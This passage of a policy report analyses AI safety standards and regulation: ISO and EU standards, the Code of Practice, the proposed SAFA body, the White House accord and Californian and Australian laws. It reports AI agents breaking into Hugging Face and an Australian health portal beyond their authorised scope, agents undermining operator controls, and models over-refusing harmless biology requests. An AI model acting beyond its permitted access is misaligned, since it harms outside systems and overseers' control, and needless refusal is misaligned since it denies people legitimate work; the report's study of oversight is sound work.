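Roberts and Ziosi consider the fast procedures still too slow for AI and warn that lighter scrutiny makes it easier for companies to capture the result. The warning about capture is well founded, but speed is less of a problem when the document already exists, because the committee's chair can start the ballot alone and the vote takes eight weeks. In that case most of the time goes into writing the document, which somebody other than the committee can do.

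### What the published documents require

The established bodies have published a good deal on AI, but little of it restricts a dangerous activity.

| Document | What it contains | Does it restrict a dangerous activity? |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) | Requirements for an organisation's AI management system | No |
| ISO/IEC 23894 (2023) | Guidance on managing AI risks | No |
| ISO/IEC TR 5469 (2024) | Information on AI and functional safety | No |
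| ISO/IEC Guide 51 (2014) | Advice to committees on writing safety into standards | No |
| ETSI EN 304 223 (2026) | Baseline security requirements for AI models and systems | Partly, by limiting what an AI system may access |
| IEEE 7003 (2024) | Processes for dealing with bias | No |
| NIST AI Risk Management Framework (2023) | Voluntary advice on governing, mapping, measuring and managing risk | No |

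As with ISO/IEC 42001, a company that follows ISO/IEC 23894 still decides which risks to accept. The technical report on functional safety discusses using AI in equipment, such as an emergency brake, that keeps a machine safe when something fails. It also discusses using conventional safety equipment to contain a faulty AI system. SC 42 then started work on a technical specification, TS 22440, to add requirements. Both the report and the specification concern accidents more than misuse.

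Guide 51 is old but still useful to drafters because it tells committees to reduce risk in a fixed order: design the hazard out, add protective devices, then warn users about what remains. For AI models, filtering the training data belongs to the first step and request classifiers to the second. Warnings are almost useless against deliberate misuse, because the person who reads them is the one who intends the harm. The Guide also asks committees to consider misuse that follows from readily predictable human behaviour, such as standing on an office chair, but this criterion is less suited to people who study a filter in order to defeat it.

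ETSI, a European standards body for telecommunications and computing, wrote EN 304 223 mainly to protect AI systems from attackers who poison training data, steal models or hide instructions in documents. One requirement also protects other people from the AI system, because developers and operators must give it only the permissions it needs on other systems (least privilege) and assess the risk of granting them.

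IEEE, a US-based association of engineers, is also preparing criteria for evaluating large language models (P3419). NIST has come closer to addressing misuse. In draft guidelines from 2024 and 2025, it asks developers to estimate how people could misuse a model and to manage that risk before release. The guidelines are voluntary and set no limit on either kind of error. The ISO standard on synthetic DNA, which includes a provision on screening, deals more directly with a dangerous activity than anything in the table.

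### How a European standard gets legal force

The European Union has tied standards to its AI law more closely than anyone else. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission requests and that gives those who follow it a presumption of compliance with EU law. European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the route for the AI Act:

1. The Commission asks the European standards bodies for standards on particular legal requirements. For AI it named ten areas: risk management, data quality, logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy, robustness, cybersecurity, quality management and conformity assessment.
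2. JTC 21, a committee that the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC set up in June 2021, writes the drafts. Commission officials attend its meetings but do not draft.
3. National standards bodies comment and vote, and CEN and CENELEC publish the standard.
4. The Commission checks the text against the Act. If it is satisfied, it cites the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

The citation gives the standard legal effect. Authorities then presume that a company following it meets the legal requirements it covers, and an authority that disagrees has to prove otherwise. This could help preserve safe uses, because a company that knows what is enough to comply has less reason to restrict its product further out of caution. The presumption also makes a bad standard more harmful, because a careless company could follow a lenient one and still be presumed to comply.

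The Commission first requested the standards in 2023. A year later its Joint Research Centre reported that drafting was slower than expected and that members often struggled to agree even on the scope of a standard. In October 2025 the governing boards of the two bodies took what CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls exceptional measures to have the standards ready by the end of 2026. A small group of experts who were already active would finish six of the most delayed drafts. If a draft passed the enquiry, the bodies would skip the final vote and leave comments from the enquiry for the next version.

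That last measure disadvantages anyone whose work a standard interrupts. Outsiders first get a full chance to object at the enquiry, and a hospital could be right that a requirement is unworkable and still have to follow it until the next edition. According to the law firm CMS, several members of the technical committee warned that the measures could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

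CEN and CENELEC adopted the first standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 12 July 2026, and it took legal effect on 14 October, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) explains that providers of high-risk systems who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17 of the Act, which requires a quality management system. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a framework for governance, life-cycle control, and documentation, which makes it another process standard. The European Commission had asked for it because the goals and definitions of the international standard, ISO/IEC 42001, did not match the Act, so a company already certified to that standard may have to redo some of the work.

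Standards on more technical subjects have taken longer. In July 2026, CEN-CENELEC's standards on logging, *prEN 18229-1* (2026), and cybersecurity, *prEN 18282* (2026), were still drafts.

The EU responded by moving the deadlines in its Digital Omnibus of July 2026. According to National Law Review's *EU AI Act Readiness*, duties for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, and those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. One purpose was to allow time to finish the standards, according to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026). Waiting for the standards spares companies from having to comply before they know how, but it also delays protection for people who apply for jobs or loans by 16 months.

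Outsiders have also found the committee's work hard to follow. According to an article on the AI Standards Hub, understanding the drafts used to require insider access to meetings or piecing together fragments of minutes. The European Ombudsman's *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026) reports that the Ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission for more openness on 27 November 2026. An Ombudsman document on a complaint shows that the complainant had already met Commission staff in January 2025 to ask about transparency rules and the mix of experts on JTC 21.

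### The Code of Practice for general-purpose models

None of these European standards deals specifically with frontier models. The Commission's ten areas concern high-risk systems. The Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and until a harmonised standard for those models exists, the Act lets developers use a voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply. Following the Code gives no presumption of conformity.

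Independent experts drafted the Code in about ten months, with comments from roughly a thousand participants, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its transparency and copyright chapters apply to all general-purpose models, while its safety and security chapter applies only to those that pose systemic risk under the Act. Developers who sign the safety and security chapter must always assess four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control over the model; and harmful manipulation.

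For each danger, the developer defines levels of risk in advance and says which it will accept. It then tests the model and adds safeguards. It may continue to develop, release or use the model only if it judges the remaining risk acceptable. Otherwise it must take further measures, which can include restricting the model or withdrawing it from the market.

This is a conditional prohibition ("must not release until"), and it comes much closer to restricting a dangerous activity than the ISO documents do. Like OpenAI's framework, it has the weakness that the developer chooses how much risk to accept. Regulators can question that choice, but the Code gives them no common figure to compare it with. The Code also doesn't limit how many legitimate requests the safeguards may block.

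### What a standards body can settle

Standards bodies routinely do the kind of work needed to fill many of the gaps described in earlier sections. Companies use different words for similar thresholds and count false blocks in different ways. SC 42 already maintains a vocabulary, ISO/IEC 22989, and Roberts and Ziosi report that it is adding terms for advanced AI. Agreed definitions of a session, a refusal and a universal jailbreak would let a regulator compare two companies' reports without first working out what each had counted.

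Test methods are another traditional strength of standards bodies. The ISO/IEC directives encourage laboratories to try out a method together by not counting the time this takes toward a project's deadline. A standard could also set rules for collecting and protecting reference data, such as the samples of legitimate requests from each profession.

World trade rules could spread the result. Under the World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade, governments are supposed to base their technical regulations on existing international standards. A country that demanded a very different test of false blocks might have to justify it. But Article 2.4 exempts cases where the international standard would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim, and Roberts and Ziosi note that countries diverge in practice. The agreement also covers only goods, and a model that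 customers use over the internet looks more like a service, so the rule may not apply to the products that matter most here.

### What it cannot settle

Standards bodies lack people who know frontier models well. In 2019 Cihon found that the leading laboratories were largely absent from the committees, and years later several of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees said the same of OpenAI and other advanced AI companies. One reason is that a chatbot, unlike a phone, works well without a common standard. Another is the effort of joining. One interviewee estimated that a newcomer needs more than 18 months to become comfortable with the process, by which time the length of tasks that models can complete would have grown more than twentyfold. OpenAI did join Appia as a founding member, so the companies may object less to standards than to committees where they would be newcomers.

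A standards committee also has no right to examine an unreleased model. It depends on what developers publish, or on members who work for those developers and may not be free to discuss the model.

Hazards whose details must stay secret are even harder to handle. The secretariat must send each committee draft to all participating and observing countries, the enquiry draft goes to every national body, and anyone can buy the finished standard. A list of questions that reveal whether a model can help make a pathogen could not safely go through this process. The directives offer a partial workaround by letting ISO and IEC appoint a maintenance agency for a document that needs frequent changes. The standard could describe how to run and score the test, and a trusted laboratory could keep the questions.

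The most important thing standards bodies lack is the authority to decide how much risk is acceptable. A committee can standardise how to measure the detection rate and the false-block rate, but choosing the best combination of the two requires setting H and B in the expected-loss formula. Those depend on how much a society fears an epidemic and how much it wants faster vaccine research. Guide 51 ties tolerable risk to the current values of society, which an engineering committee has no special knowledge of. One of Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees gave an example from discrimination law, saying that a standard built on the American four-fifths rule, which compares selection rates between groups, would be illegal to apply in Britain.

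### Dividing the work

Roberts and Ziosi conclude that ISO and IEC should work on "trailing-edge" problems, which are well understood, and write general procedures and management standards. Faster organisations, such as industry consortia and government AI safety institutes, would handle "leading-edge" problems and write detailed specifications to fill in the general standards. For example, ISO might require a company to test for misuse before release, and a consortium such as MLCommons would supply the current test.

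Roberts and Ziosi considered and rejected replacing the old bodies, as happened with the internet, where ISO tried to write standards but lost to the Internet Engineering Task Force, a newer and quicker group. Companies follow internet protocols because doing so benefits them, but a safety standard needs pressure from regulators and customers, who already trust the old bodies. Those bodies also have an established system of certification. Roberts and Ziosi also rejected speeding the old bodies up, because that would weaken the careful search for consensus and still leave them slower than the newcomers.

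Their evidence comes only from work on bias in language models, and they don't claim that it represents all other subjects. Standards for misuse should be easier to agree on in one respect, because countries agree more readily that nobody should help make nerve gas than on what counts as fair hiring. They should be harder in another, because a committee can discuss bias openly but not the details of a nerve agent.

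The record since then mostly supports them. EN 18286 and ISO/IEC 42001 are finished, but they are general management standards, and JTC 21's more technical drafts ran late. The Code of Practice took ten months, while the first harmonised standard took more than three years from request to citation. ETSI's security standard is the best example of the two kinds of organisation working together. The British government published a code of practice on AI security in January 2025, ETSI turned it into a technical specification that April, and the European standard followed within about a year of the code. ETSI could move quickly because the government had already written the text and consulted on it.

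However, dividing the work this way can leave developers, the least accountable party, in control of the number that decides compliance. If a general standard requires "a recognised test" of false blocks but lets the developer choose it, the developer could comply by picking the easy XSTest over FalseReject. To prevent this, the general standard would have to say who chooses the test and how often that person must replace it, and governments would have to set the pass mark.

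### AI safety institutes as a source of methods

*The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) proposes one particular partner. The institutes have technical staff of their own, belong to governments and already work together across borders. They also don't live from selling documents, as ISO and IEC partly do, so they can publish their methods free of charge. The paper rates three groups of countries in which they might work:

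| Group | Responsiveness | Legitimacy | Expertise | Suggested subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signatories of the 2024 Seoul Declaration, ten countries and the EU | High | Low | High | Safety thresholds for frontier models |
| The United States and China, perhaps with the other signatories | Medium | Medium | High | Plans for responding to incidents |
| All members of SC 42 | Low | High | Low | Shared methods for interpreting models |

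The paper proposes using all three groups, each for different subjects. The ratings are the authors' judgement. Assigning interpretability to the group with the least expertise seems misplaced, since the paper itself reports that NIST thinks the subject needs more basic research.

The institutes have since shown that they can agree on methods. In 2026, their international network published guidance for outside evaluators that covers how to run and report a test, but not how much danger is too much. Companies still mostly set their own thresholds, a task the paper described as suitable for the like-minded countries.

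The proposal also depends on institutes with steady mandates and enough staff. The American institute is now CAISI, whose agent initiative is meant to inform industry-led standards. Many countries have little to contribute yet. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed public information on 24 countries up to August 2026. Most had fairly well-prepared institutions but were weaker in safety evaluation and in checking compliance. Fewer than 30 percent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and near misses. If the institutes wrote the methods, most members of SC 42 would vote on tests they could not run themselves.

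Under ISO/IEC rules, staff of a national institute could join a working group as experts from their country's standards body. The institute itself could not become a liaison organisation, which can comment on drafts but not vote, because liaison organisations have to be multinational. The quickest route would be for an institute to publish a test procedure and for SC 42 to adopt it as a publicly available specification in an eight-week ballot. In return for their votes, countries without an institute could ask for their own laboratories to take part in the trials that check whether the procedure gives the same result everywhere.

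## New standards bodies for frontier AI and what makes standards binding

ISO can publish an institute's test procedure after an eight-week ballot, but it can't make developers run the test. A voluntary standard restrains a reluctant company only if someone can penalize the company for violating it. Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning a standards body, provisionally called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). Meanwhile, governments are deciding how far to compel developers to follow standards.

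### Hassabis's proposal

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, set out the idea behind SAFA in July 2026 in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*. He wanted the United States to create a body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. It would need substantial funding to hire first-rate researchers and run large tests. Its board would include independent technical experts and representatives of open-source developers.

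The body would choose benchmarks and treat any model that scored above certain thresholds as a frontier model. It would encourage the developers of such models to publish technical details, secure their computers, vet key staff and fund safety research. At first, developers would voluntarily hand over each new model up to 30 days before release. Testers would look for dangerous abilities in fields such as cybersecurity and biology, and for agents that deceive people or try to get round their safeguards. Once the tests had proved reliable, any frontier model, open or closed and from any country, would have to pass them before deployment in the American market. Models below the thresholds, such as those from most start-ups and universities, would be exempt.

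Like other capability thresholds, these thresholds would not become outdated as algorithms improve. But Hassabis wants the body to update them as AI advances. If the body raised them each time the leading models got better, a model with last year's dangerous abilities would eventually fall below them and escape testing. Open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months on cyber tasks, so this could happen quickly. The body could avoid this problem by raising a threshold only when defences had improved, for example after software makers had fixed the flaws that models at that level can find.

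The review would also delay every harmless use of a model by up to a month. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and Fable 5.1 on 1 September, so a full 30-day review would have taken at least a third of the time between them. The delay would be shorter if the body tested a model while its developer was finishing other checks.

Two omissions in Hassabis's proposal matter more. It includes no test of how much legitimate work a model's safeguards block, so a developer could pass by making its model refuse nearly all biology requests. It also places the review shortly before release, which is too late to prevent harm during development, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation.

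### Why brokers obey FINRA

Hassabis's model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (Axios, 2026) describes it as the private, industry-funded watchdog that polices Wall Street. FINRA writes rules for brokerage firms, examines the firms, and can fine or expel those that break the rules. It can do this because federal law generally requires a firm that trades securities with the American public to be a member. An expelled firm loses that business. A federal agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), oversees FINRA, approves most of its rules and hears appeals against its penalties.

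The comparison with FINRA works for funding and expertise but is weaker for enforcement, because no law requires an AI developer to join a standards body before it sells a model. FINRA also polices conduct that leaves records, such as trades and payments, while an AI standards body would have to estimate model abilities that its testers might fail to find.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wanted a stronger regulator than Hassabis did. According to Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026), he favoured a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration that could block model releases from the day it opened. Both men wanted to restrict only the small class of models that could cause a catastrophe. They disagree partly about which errors to risk while the tests are still poor. Amodei's agency would block some safe models because of faulty tests, while Hassabis's voluntary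 scheme would let some dangerous models through until the tests were good enough to make compulsory. Under the expected-loss rule, Amodei's version is better if a release could cause irreversible harm on the scale of an epidemic, and Hassabis's is better if the likely damage is smaller and repairable.

### From a federal body to SAFA

Much of the industry praised Hassabis's proposal, including OpenAI's Sam Altman and Microsoft's Satya Nadella (Peers, *Hassabis' AI Standards Idea Gets Support*). Three days after Hassabis published it, Bloomberg reported that the White House was reviewing a plan based on FINRA (Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy, *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped develop that plan.

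The federal plan then stalled. *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that a draft executive order failed to win enough support inside the administration. *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* (李, 2026) adds that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had publicly opposed new regulation, and that the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards within the industry first. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with the other two on a standards body.

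The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (24 September 2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that the companies would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch SAFA by the end of the year or early in 2027. SAFA does not appear to have launched by early December.

Under the plan 李 describes, SAFA would support outside testing before release, write rules for reporting safety and security incidents, specify how developers should carry out promises they have already made, and certify auditors. Spelling out the promises could be especially useful, because they contain words such as "sufficiently" that nobody outside the company can check. The working group had discussed former officials from both parties for the top posts, and Beth Barnes, who runs METR, and Paul Christiano, who sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, as scientific advisers.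 It had not yet approached everyone on the list.

The Frontier Model Forum, founded by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, already works on safety and standards, but SAFA's planners want a body that can take part directly in testing. One person who had worked with the Forum was sceptical, and told The Information that companies and policymakers sometimes set up a new organisation in response to public worry without solving the problem. SAFA's planners have not said what it could do to a member that failed a test, and Stan notes that nobody has set out its enforcement powers.

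The planners also disagreed about whether SAFA should run tests itself, since the US government already does. ETV Bharat's *Google, OpenAI And Anthropic May Launch AI Safety Body By Early 2027* (2026) reports that industry insiders doubted whether the government's testers had enough expertise and money. If the doubts are justified, SAFA could add tests that the government can't afford. But the companies would then be paying for tests of their own products. A larger federal budget would fix the same weakness without that conflict of interest.

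### Voluntary practices from government institutes

The federal testers work at CAISI, which is now called CAISSI. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main contact in the US government for testing commercial systems. The new name is consistent with an executive order that, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, tells federal agencies to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence".

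In October 2026, CAISSI and two federal security agencies published ten voluntary practices for incidents during training and evaluation. They cover agents that undermine an operator's controls without being told to. Under the practices, developers should watch for unexpected activity, shut it down, confirm that they have contained the agents before work resumes, and notify the government. The practices apply while a model is still in the laboratory, unlike a review before release.

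Britain's AISI took up the same problem in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), published on 12 October. The Prime Minister had promised in September to work towards standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency. AISI argues that progress in AI has outpaced several of the practices developers use to manage risk, especially now that risks emerge during development. Daws (2026) reports in *AISI outlines priorities to tackle frontier AI evaluation gaps* that the practices AISI wants most urgently address gaps in how developers train and evaluate frontier models. AISI wants to develop the practices with companies and other institutes rather than impose requirements, and says they could later inform formal technical standards.

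ETSI's security standard, which began as a British government code of practice, shows that this route can work in about a year. But the wording would have to become much more exact on the way. Take the American advice to confirm containment before agents resume work. After Artifactory crashed in July, OpenAI's staff blocked the flaws they knew about and restarted the cyber tests two days later, and might have believed that they had followed such advice. A requirement would have to say what counts as confirmation, perhaps like this invented clause:

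> After an agent acts outside its authorised scope, the operator shall not restart similar work until a named person outside the project has confirmed how this happened, that the same route no longer works, and that testers have looked for other routes.

This would delay some harmless experiments, since a team can't always find the cause of a strange event quickly. The operator could limit these delays by stopping only agents with similar tools and permissions.

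### The White House accord

In September 2026 President Trump and six large technology companies signed an accord on internal controls and outside auditing. It is voluntary. On 3 December, officials met the signatories (SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic) and set dates, according to CNA (2026):

| Date | What the companies agreed |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety |
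| 31 December 2026 | Announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems "in unexpected ways" |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls in place |
| 31 January 2027 | Aim to have an independent committee of the board meet to review compliance |

The order is awkward because a company can hire its auditor a month before it has standards for the auditor to check it against. The standards are also internal, so an auditor could truthfully report that a company had met a very weak one. The companies promised only to "aim" for the board committee's date.

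The accord still has some value. It covers both Meta and Nvidia, whose leaders opposed new regulation, and it deals with the kind of failure that led to the Hugging Face break-in. A fixed date makes it easy for reporters to check who has hired an auditor. A company that publicly lied about it could face a complaint under ordinary American law on deceptive business practices. But a signatory that openly missed every date would lose only goodwill.

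### Laws in California and Australia

California's SB 53 uses disclosure to give voluntary standards some legal force. A large frontier developer must publish and follow a safety framework that describes how it incorporates national standards, international standards and the industry's agreed best practices. If OpenAI wrote a SAFA test into its framework and then skipped the test, it could be breaking state law even though SAFA had no powers of its own. OpenAI could drop the test later, but it would have to publish the change and its reasons.

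The state's Attorney General can seek up to $1 million for each violation. A company at the law's revenue threshold, $500 million a year, takes in about $1.37 million a day, so the maximum fine for one violation is about 18 hours of its revenue. For a purely commercial decision, compliance pays only if

s·P > G

where s is the chance of getting caught, P is the penalty and G is what the company gains from the breach. If the chance is one in two, a $1 million penalty deters only breaches worth less than $500,000. Releasing a model a week early could be worth far more than that. Bad publicity and lawsuits add to P, but nobody can put a reliable figure on them.

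Another California bill, SB 813, would have rewarded developers for getting their AI models certified. As introduced in 2025, it would have had the Attorney General approve private organisations to certify models, and given developers with a certificate some protection when people sued over injury or damage. The private organisations would write the detailed safety requirements, and a developer that broke them would risk losing the certificate and the protection. Such a reward appeals most to companies that expect lawsuits. Like other paid assessors, the certifiers might compete to be lenient unless the state withdrew approval from lenient ones. AB 1405, a bill from the same year, would require AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, where the public could report dishonest auditors.

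Australia plans to go further than California. An OpenAI agent broke into the country's Medicare statistics portal on 18 June 2026, and OpenAI told the government only in September, according to Boston 25 News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*. On 10 November the government announced that it would legislate standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, and propose a new regulator to enforce them. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) lists the planned duties. Companies would have to:

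- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment;
- identify and manage serious risks;
- allow independent evaluation of their models;
- notify the government of incidents rapidly;
- publish a safety and security framework;
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes.

The last duty could keep the law from becoming outdated faster than parliament can amend it, because a technical body would revise the tests while the law stayed the same. This would give that body a good deal of power, so the choice of body matters.

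Most of the details are undecided. The government has promised "significant penalties" without giving a figure, and it has not said whether the law will cover companies based on computation, capability, revenue or something else. None of the six duties requires a company to measure how much legitimate work its safeguards block.

Heavy penalties can also discourage companies from reporting incidents. If reporting leads to a certain fine of $10 million, and a company that stays silent has a 10 percent chance of being discovered, reporting is cheaper on average only if the penalty for concealment is more than $100 million. As a partial remedy, an Australian parliamentary committee recommended in October expanding "limited use" protections, which restrict how regulators can use what a company voluntarily discloses. The government has agreed to explore similar protections but has not said whether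 it will legislate them. They would reduce the risk a company takes by reporting, but if they were too broad, a careless company could avoid penalties by reporting its own failures.

The schemes differ most in who chooses the rule and what a company loses by breaking it:

| Scheme | Who decides the content | Cost of a breach |
|---|---|---|
| SAFA, planned | Probably its member companies | Not yet set out |
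| AISI and CAISSI practices | Government institutes, with advice from industry | None |
| White House accord | Mostly each company | No legal penalty for missing a date |
| California's SB 53 | Each developer, which must explain its use of outside standards | Up to $1 million per violation |
| California's SB 813, as introduced | Private certifiers with state approval | Loss of the certificate and of protection in court |
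| Australia's plan | Parliament and the government, perhaps with outside technical standards | Unspecified financial penalties |

A US federal law could replace this patchwork, but it is unlikely to pass soon if the president opposes it. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, counts at least 250 Democratic seats in the House and 56 in the Senate after the November elections. Overriding a veto takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so even if every Democrat voted to override, they would need 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators. Wiblin is more hopeful about narrower measures, such as mandatory incident reports to Congress. These reports would at least give a standards committee evidence about which failures actually happen.

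### A penalty can also block safe uses

Sanctions differ in how much they affect safe uses of a model. A fine takes money from the developer but doesn't affect its customers. Withdrawing a model from a market costs the developer much more, up to about $41 million a month for a company that earns all of its $500 million annual revenue there. But it also takes the model away from every hospital, school and programmer who was using it safely.

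A regulator that has only fines and bans may find one too weak and the other too destructive to use. A standard could add an intermediate option by requiring a developer whose model fails a cyber test to restrict its advanced cyber functions to verified users until it passes. Everyone else could continue to use the model for accounting or translation. OpenAI has already released GPT-6 Astra in roughly this way, so the technical means exist. The regulator could reserve complete withdrawal for dangers that a developer can't separate from the rest of the model.

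### Who gets to write the rules

Aidan Gomez, head of the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American laboratories of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that he accepts the need for rules but disputes who should write them, who should have a say and who should benefit.

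His suspicion has a precedent in a 1980 vote on an American electrical code. A private fire-safety association was about to approve plastic pipes for electrical wiring. Makers of the rival steel pipes, who had raised safety concerns about plastic, recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the change. It failed by 394 votes to 390. Many state and local governments copied the code into law, so the vote kept plastic pipes out of many buildings. In 1988 the Supreme Court ruled in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* that the steel makers could not claim immunity from antitrust law by arguing that they had only tried to influence legislation.

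Open-weight developers could lose a similar vote. If SAFA required every frontier model to have a classifier that screens requests, no open-weight model could comply, however harmless, because its users can delete the classifier. A performance rule would be fairer. It could require that skilled testers with a fixed budget fail to get useful help with a biological weapon, and let the developer meet that requirement with a classifier, with filtered training data, or by showing that the model never had the ability. Some open-weight models would fail this test too, but only because testers got such help from them.

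Hassabis's federal proposal partly addressed this concern by including open-source representatives on the board and exempting models below the frontier, so a small start-up would have nothing to comply with. But SAFA is a separate body, and its membership rules are still unsettled. 李 reports that Meta and many open-source developers are not expected to join the first round, although SAFA's standards could cover them later if their models reach the thresholds. They would then have to pass tests that their competitors had written without them. SAFA could prevent this by giving them votes before it approves the first test, and by publishing objections along with its replies.

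Incumbents could abuse their position by excluding rivals, but they also have reason to be lenient wherever a rule would reduce their own sales. A body controlled by three closed-model companies might be strict about publishing parameters and lenient about its members' internal testing, even though that testing produced the worst incidents of 2026. Giving seats to Cohere or Meta would help with the bias against publishing parameters but not much with the leniency on testing, because all developers want freedom in their own laboratories. Only members who don't sell models, such as hospitals, security teams and public-health agencies, would have a reason to object to lax testing rules.

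Antitrust law also limits what standards bodies can do. American courts usually tolerate competitors who agree on how to measure safety, because a common test helps buyers compare products. They are much more suspicious of competitors who agree to withhold products. Hassabis suggested that his standards body could coordinate a slowdown if the situation became serious enough. If a federal agency supervised it, the body could argue that it was carrying out public policy. Three competitors acting alone would have a weaker defence. It would be legally safer for SAFA to publish the test result and let each company, or a government, decide whether to release the model. Governments could also pass a narrow antitrust exemption for agreements on specified dangers.

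### Risky work outside the scheme

A standard that binds only some developers may move dangerous work instead of stopping it. If a scheme covers a share c of risky activity and stops a fraction d of that, and a fraction m of the people it stops succeed elsewhere, the overall reduction is

c·d·(1 − m)

In an invented example, a scheme that covers 70 percent of risky activity and stops 90 percent of what it covers appears to prevent 63 percent of the total. If half of the people it stops get the same help from a model outside the scheme, it prevents only 31.5 percent. Displacement also reduces the harm from false blocks, because a biologist whose work is wrongly blocked by a member's filter can use a non-member's model. A strict scheme with partial coverage can therefore do little except send both risky and honest users to the least careful supplier.

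Hassabis would apply the test to any frontier model that anyone wants to deploy in the United States, wherever it comes from. Market access gives companies that sell subscriptions a strong incentive to comply, but it works less well for open-weight models such as Kimi K3. American cloud companies could refuse to host a model that failed, but people who had already downloaded it could keep running it on their own machines. Australia's plan has the same limitation and offers access to a smaller market.

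*23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends that governments avoid measures that systematically put more cautious laboratories and countries at a disadvantage, or that are likely to concentrate power in a few companies. These aims conflict in SAFA's case. A small voluntary club puts its careful members at a disadvantage because its rules don't bind other developers. If a government extended the club's rules to all developers, the burden would be equal, but the club's founders would have power over their rivals. The solution is for a government to extend the rules to everyone and, at the same time, take over the final decision on their content, much as the SEC approves FINRA's rules.

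### Meta's case for company-level responsibility

Zuckerberg has rejected industry-wide coordination on safety standards. According to ETV Bharat, Meta's position is that no public or private body should govern AI, and that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products. Huang similarly calls AI safety an engineering problem that companies should solve themselves, and warns that regulation could slow innovation.

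When developers choose their own safeguards, one developer's mistake affects only its own customers, and other developers may show that it was avoidable. In the *RefusalBench* tests, Claude Opus 4.7 refused most prompts about harmless proteins and Grok 4.20 refused very few, yet both refused every plainly dangerous prompt. If a standards body had made Opus 4.7's safeguards compulsory in the spring, biologists would have had no alternative, and nobody would have learned that a much lower rate of false refusals was possible. The science is also so new that a committee could easily choose the wrong method and then defend it for years.

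The argument is strongest for harms to a company's own customers, who can leave, and much weaker for harms to outsiders. Competition for customers did not protect Hugging Face and the Australian health department when OpenAI's agents broke into their systems, because neither was choosing among AI models. Lawsuits may compensate such victims, but no company could pay for an epidemic. A single careless developer can also cause a catastrophe even if all the others act responsibly.

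Meta's objection applies much more to rules about methods than to rules about measurement. Meta has already agreed under the White House accord to hire an external auditor. If all six signatories had their auditors run the same tests for misuse that safeguards miss and legitimate requests they block, and publish the results, each company could still design its own safeguards. Customers could see which filters were needlessly strict, and governments could set a minimum level of protection only for dangers that reach people outside the company.
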